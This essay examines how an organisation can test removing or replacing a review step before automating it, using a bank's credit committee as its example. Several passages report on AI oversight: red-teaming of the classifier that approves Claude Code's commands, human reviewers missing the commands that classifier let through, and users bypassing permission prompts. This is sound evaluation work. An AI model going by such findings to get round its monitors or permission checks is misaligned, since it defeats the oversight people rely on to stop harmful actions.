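The laboratory set the threshold of 0.60 partly by looking at its own four worked examples, so we should expect those examples to give sensible results. It also reports that raising the threshold by 14% would not change the decisions at single gates in these examples, which shows that the decisions are stable but not that they are right. In July 2026 the laboratory was still comparing the protocol with past automation decisions and had no results. It also had not tested whether two analysts would fill in the 40 fields the same way, and several of those fields are judgments on a scale from 1 to 5.

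One part of the fallback score seems backwards. A role gets 0.2 for risk if the person in it detects new kinds of threat, and 0.8 if not. In the protocol's example, the loan officer doesn't detect them, and the role's fallback score is 0.61. If the officer did, the score would fall to about 0.44, so the role would look safer to automate because the officer is better at spotting new frauds. Perhaps the laboratory meant to measure how vulnerable the current process is, but the score is supposed to measure what the bank would lose.

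The density measure has a different weakness in that it barely changes when a short step is automated. If a loan takes ten hours of work and the committee spends ten minutes on it, automating the committee's decision raises the density by less than two percentage points. A legally required signature also cancels the warning, even if the signer spends 1.2 seconds on it, as Cigna's doctors did, but a voluntary committee that catches a quarter of the bad loans does not cancel it. When a role fails the fourth gate, the remedy is to add a human supervisor, but Green found that people usually can't make that arrangement work.

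For the bank in the example, the biggest problem is that the protocol scores roles, and the credit meeting isn't a role. Software might be able to do most of each of six people's jobs, but the property lender still learns about the shopping centre only because a colleague is in the same room. The bank could enter the meeting as a task, since the protocol allows a process to be split into tasks. But the fields cover training time, years of experience and headcount, and none covers what people learn from each other.

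The protocol has some practical value because it requires a bank to record its reasons before it automates anything, and it includes questions that project teams easily forget, such as how long the bank could manage if the system failed. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could adjust the settings to justify a cut it had already chosen, and they want it to log and approve every adjustment. The scores would be more useful if the bank completed the six inquiries first and didn't use the scores to replace them.

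### Other recent methods

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) presents an economic model of a company dropping the checks between steps. It defines an AI chain as a series of consecutive steps that AI performs, with a person checking only the final output. Longer chains save checking time but are more likely to fail, because every step has to succeed.

Suppose AI reads a borrower's accounts, calculates the ratios and drafts the credit paper, and gets each step right 95% of the time. All three steps are then right 86% of the time. If a check takes ten minutes and a failed attempt starts again, checking only at the end takes about 12 minutes on average, compared with 32 for checking every step. This is a strong case for checking only at the end, provided the person reading the finished paper can spot a wrong ratio. But the calculation treats checks only as a way to verify output, and so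 leaves out most of the functions in the bank's table.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes FRAME, a method that runs the same realistic tasks with panels of people and in large numbers of automated trials. Comparing the results shows where people rely on the AI, correct it or give up on it. A transport company could use this to decide whether AI can plan routes and notify customers by itself, and where dispatchers still need to review its output. The bank could use it to find out which applications need a loan officer's judgment, but would learn less about the meeting, because panel members do separate tasks and wouldn't hear from a colleague who had just lent to the shop next door.

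There seems to be no study comparing organisations that investigated their steps before automating with organisations that didn't. The case for investigating first is that it takes little effort and is supported by examples like the radiotherapy department, where staff looked at what they already did and found a valuable meeting and a weak check.

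## How to test removing or replacing a step

The regional bank now has a list of things its Tuesday credit meeting seems to do, but the list is based on only one year's minutes, four visits and some interviews. The bank can get better evidence by experimenting, and it makes sense to run experiments that don't affect real loans before dropping the meeting for anyone.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that somebody places in a workflow to measure a checkpoint's catch rate. Suppose the bank's risk officer adds 40 fictitious applications to a year's meetings. Each has a fault that should stop the loan, and the committee stops 26. Its catch rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 78%. Halving the interval's width would take about 160 seeded applications. Discussing 40 fictitious applications takes 40 hours of the members' time, which costs £3,200.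 Somebody also has to withdraw the approved ones before they go any further.

The bank should also break the result down by type of fault. If the committee stopped 19 of 20 applications with inflated sales figures but only 7 of 20 with a hidden link to another borrower, software could perhaps take over checking the sales figures, but hidden links would need a better check than the meeting provides.

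The 65% is far above the 27% from the minutes because every seed contains a fault somebody could find, whereas some of the firms that failed were sound when they borrowed. The seeds also include only the kinds of fault the risk officer has thought of.

Airports test screeners by projecting images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real passengers' bags and recording whether the screener reacts. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who detected more of the projected images also did better in covert tests, in which someone tried to smuggle a real item through. But screeners overall found 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower share than of the projected images. Some projections look artificial, and screeners may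 come to recognise them.

Seeded errors are therefore better for comparing checkers, or one year with the next, than for estimating how many real errors get through. Comparisons still require many seeded errors. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needs about 100 projections per screener for a rough comparison, and over 200 on average if a poor score has consequences such as retraining. The bank's 40 seeds are too few to rank its six committee members.

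The catch rate also depends on how often errors turn up. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into a hospital's routine screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that routine screening had missed.

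This is most likely because people search less thoroughly for things they rarely find, although the later session was also obviously an experiment. A bank that tested its committee with an afternoon of faulty applications would probably overestimate how many the committee normally catches. Seeding errors can also help people catch more real ones by making errors less rare, and airports do it partly for this reason.

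The method also works on automated checks, provided the people who built the checks haven't seen the seeds. Anthropic had a safety company, Apollo Research, attack the classifier that approves Claude Code's commands. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the attacks and kept others back. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks it had seen, and Apollo then tested the new version on the rest. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The re-checking function in Maven needs a test like this.

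### Running the new process beside the old one

In shadow running, the new process handles real cases at the same time as the old one, but only the old one's decisions take effect. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British trial that ran an AI system this way. Radiologists and other clinicians couldn't see the system's output, so its mistakes couldn't harm a patient. Researchers reviewed the output afterwards.

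Suppose the bank runs its scoring software this way for a year, and the software disagrees with the committee on 60 of the 600 loans. To judge which was right, the bank could give those files to an experienced lender from outside, who has plenty of time and doesn't know who or what made each decision. Suppose the lender sides with the software on 40 of them.

| | Loans | Committee right | Software right |
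|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| They agree | 540 | 510 | 510 |
| All loans | 600 | 530 (88%) | 550 (92%) |

If the bank examines only the disagreements and assumes that every other decision was correct, it will estimate the committee's accuracy at 93% and the software's at 97%. It will correctly find that the software got 20 more loans right, but it will miss the 30 loans that both got wrong. To estimate how many both got wrong, the bank also has to examine a random sample of the loans on which they agreed.

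When Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested AI code reviewers against 90 reference answers in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, they rechecked all 90 and changed 11. If they had rechecked only the answers that a reviewer disputed, every correction would have made the reviewer look better.

When the committee refuses a borrower the software would have accepted, shadow running can't show how the loan would have turned out, because it was never made. Shadow running also doesn't change how people behave, so analysts still prepare for Tuesday's questions and nobody has begun to rely on the software. *AI as an intervention* treats silent trials, the medical name for shadow running, as preparation for an experiment that measures patients' outcomes. There is no formal guidance on running them in healthcare, according to research cited in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

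### Skipping the step for some cases

In a random bypass, a computer picks some cases at random to skip the step, and the organisation compares their outcomes with those of the other cases. Because the choice is random, a large enough difference can be attributed to the step.

The best recent example is from Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to a process in which AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists then read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*).

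The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and screening may have missed. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93 in groups of about 53,000 women each. The difference could easily be chance, and the true effect could be anything from about a third fewer cancers to nearly a fifth more. But the trial was designed to test whether the AI arrangement was unacceptably worse, and it wasn't. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* notes that the AI also helped radiologists spot cancers, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if a hospital dropped the second reader without adding that help.

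The bank has far fewer cases. If 300 loans skip the meeting and 300 don't, it can expect seven or eight failed borrowers in each group over five years, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. It would do better to compare a more common outcome, such as missed payments in the first year.

What the test measures also depends on when analysts learn which loans will skip the meeting. If they find out after finishing their papers, they prepare every loan as if the committee would see it, so the comparison measures what the committee catches but not how much more careful analysts are when they expect a review. If they find out at the start, the comparison includes both. The bank could tell analysts at the start for half of the skipped loans and after the papers are finished for the other half, then have somebody count the mistakes in each set of papers.

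A random bypass also can't show the full effect of removing the meeting, because members still learn from the loans they do discuss. A staggered rollout gives a better estimate by changing a few branches at a time, preferably in random order, and comparing them with branches that haven't changed yet. Indiana's welfare rollout allowed such a comparison even though it wasn't planned as an experiment. But a bank with 12 branches has only 12 units to compare, and one local factory closure could distort the result. The comparison also ends when the last branch changes, so a few branches should keep the old process until bad loans have had time to show up.

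After the bank removes the meeting, it should keep sending a small random sample of loans through the full review. Reviewing a tenth of the loans would cost £4,800 a year in members' time instead of £48,000. The sample has to be random, because reviewing only the loans that the software flags would show nothing about the others. Reviewers should also make their decisions before they see the software's.

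Larger organisations can learn more from reviewing a sample of decisions. An insurer that reviewed 1,000 of its 100,000 claims and found 20 wrong could estimate its error rate at between about 1.3% and 3.1%, and would probably notice if the rate later doubled.

### Disasters too rare for a trial

Suppose the bank drops the meeting and its next 300 loans cause no disaster. If each loan has a chance p of causing one, the chance of seeing none in n loans is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

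| Loans without a disaster | Rates ruled out | Time at 600 loans a year |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1% | 6 months |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 5 years |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% | 50 years |

The bank would therefore need 50 years without a disaster to rule out a rate above one in 10,000. Showing that removing the step had made disasters more likely would be even harder. A trial would need about 235,000 loans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one to two in 10,000.

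*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no deaths or complications. The true risk may be much lower than this bound, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. The bound can also be too optimistic, because it assumes that future cases resemble past ones. For example, thirty thousand loans made during a property boom provide little evidence about the risk of lending during a crash.

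When a trial can't settle the question, the bank has to reason about how a disaster would happen. For example, three branches might lend to companies with the same owner, and all three loans might fail together when property prices drop. If people would notice the connection only at the meeting, the bank doesn't need a trial to know that removing the meeting is dangerous.

Near-misses are useful because they happen often enough to count. If one application in 100 has a hidden link to another borrower, the bank will see about six a year and can check whether the remaining steps catch them. Rare losses from such links don't show that the bank can safely drop the meeting, because the meeting may be why they are rare.

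It can also limit the damage from any one decision or faulty rule. The software might approve loans only up to £500,000 each, and no more than £5 million a week in total. A fault could still cost the bank a lot of money, but somebody would have a chance to notice it before the losses became ruinous.

Finally, the removal should be reversible. The bank can suspend the meeting for two years without abolishing it, keep the old forms working, and write down beforehand what would bring the meeting back and who would decide. Enough people also have to remember how to judge a loan, and the random sample of loans lets the committee keep practising. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues assume in the Santander protocol that a role's score for lost know-how rises by 0.03 a year as AI takes over routine cases. At that rate, a role scoring 0.56 today would pass the limit of 0.70 in under five years. Nobody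 has measured the rate, but the hospital specialists who said their intuition was rusting noticed it within months.

### Replacing the meeting piece by piece

The bank can go through the list of functions and find the cheapest adequate replacement for each, so it doesn't have to choose between the meeting and the software.

| What the meeting does | What could replace it | Kind of replacement |
|---|---|---|
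| Stops managers lending to friends | Two approvals already in the payment system | Nothing new |
| Catches bad loans | Software scores every loan, and two lenders read the large or doubtful ones | Machine check and selective human review |
| Notices too many loans to one area | An automatic total for each area and owner before approval | Machine check |
| Gives analysts time to gather evidence | A two-day hold when an analyst lists an open question | Delay |
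| Trains junior analysts | A monthly session on the random sample | Selective human review |

Having two lenders spend 20 minutes each on 150 loans a year costs £8,000. The random sample brings the total to £12,800, about a quarter of the meeting's cost.

Each replacement can fail in a different way, so the bank should test them separately where it can. For example, an automatic total will be wrong if one owner's companies appear under different names, and the bank can test for this by planting linked borrowers. Some of the meeting's value may also come from doing these things together, as when a question about one loan reminds somebody of another. The table doesn't include that value.

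### When one AI system checks another

A second AI system would be cheaper than two lenders, but it helps only when it doesn't make the same mistakes as the scoring software. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Some of this agreement may arise because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

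Newer models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

In 10,000 decisions, a model that is wrong 8% of the time makes 800 mistakes. A second, equally accurate model with independent errors would catch 736 of them. If both models were wrong on the same decision 7.7 times as often as they would be with independent errors, the second would catch only about 310.

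Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models ρ is 0.56, so they provide about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. By the formula, adding any number of equally similar models would never bring the total above 1/ρ, or about 1.8.

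The benchmark may exaggerate how correlated the models' errors are, because good models will all seem to make the same mistake when the official answer to a question is wrong. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between two different kinds of AI judge.

Choosing a different model can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer.

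The reviewer's ability seems to matter a great deal. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models reviewed and rewrote each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed its own solutions, it repaired three and broke three, leaving 91.4% correct. GPT-5.5, which was weaker at these problems, repaired three of Claude's solutions and broke 13, lowering the share to 82.8%. Claude's review raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that were correct from 71.6% to 89.7%. A weaker independent reviewer can make decisions worse, at least if it can rewrite them.

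A model can also find some of its own mistakes. GPT-5.5's review of its own solutions raised their score to 84.5%. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models recognised 70 of 89 proven security flaws in code they had written themselves. However, the test included only flawed code, so a model that flagged everything would have scored perfectly.

Errors that reach a second check have already got past an earlier one, so they are harder to catch. Shen and colleagues had Claude 5.5 models review 55 faulty code changes that had passed a benchmark's tests, and the models accepted at least 45% of them at every setting. Whether 32 of the 55 were really faulty is debatable. But two of the researchers work for a company whose product relies on AI reviewers, so they had no obvious reason to make such reviewers look bad.

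The same thing happens when people check after a machine. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers stopped 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only 5% (6 of 116) of those the classifier missed. Keeping human approval in addition to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The bank would therefore probably gain more from a program that reads different information, such as the borrower's bank statements, than from another model reading the same application.

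### Sorting by stakes and reversibility

People's time is best spent on decisions that could do a lot of harm and are hard to undo.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Little at stake | Software decides, and people review a random sample | Software decides after a short hold |
| A lot at stake | Software decides provisionally, and a person reviews it soon afterwards | A person approves it first |

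A decision's place in this table often changes as it takes effect. The bank can withdraw a conditional loan offer fairly easily but can't easily get the money back after paying it out, so the software could make the offer at once and a lender could review it before the bank pays.

Claude Code's automatic mode similarly uses a classifier designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. On its harm scale of 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the user has to approve actions manually again. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

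A decision is reversible only if somebody notices in time that it was wrong. An insurer can easily reverse a refusal, but most patients never appeal. Sorting decisions by size also gives people a reason to get round the limit, for instance by splitting one £600,000 loan into two.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Sorting changes how often reviewers see bad loans. If 15 of the bank's 600 loans are bad, a reviewer who reads them all sees one bad loan in every 40. If the software picks out 150 loans that include 12 of the bad ones, the reviewer sees about one in every 13. Judging by the mammogram experiment, lenders will then probably search more carefully, though nobody will read the other three bad loans unless they fall in the random sample. But a lender who reads only loans the software has approved will find even fewer errors than one who reads them all, and will see the software's recommendation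 to approve beside each loan.

That recommendation can have a large effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers first built trust with ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. People might learn to distrust a real product that was wrong that often, but they would get less practice at noticing errors from one that was nearly always right.

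High volume also reduces attention. Anthropic's testers, for example, caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that the European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. People who approve nearly everything may also remove the checkpoint themselves. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permission requests or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

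The number of cases a reviewer gets should depend on how many she can read properly. If each loan takes 20 minutes to review and she has three hours a day for reviews, the software can send her nine. If it flags 30 a day, the bank has to hire more reviewers, flag fewer loans or accept that she will skim. Planting a few errors each month would show whether she has started skimming.
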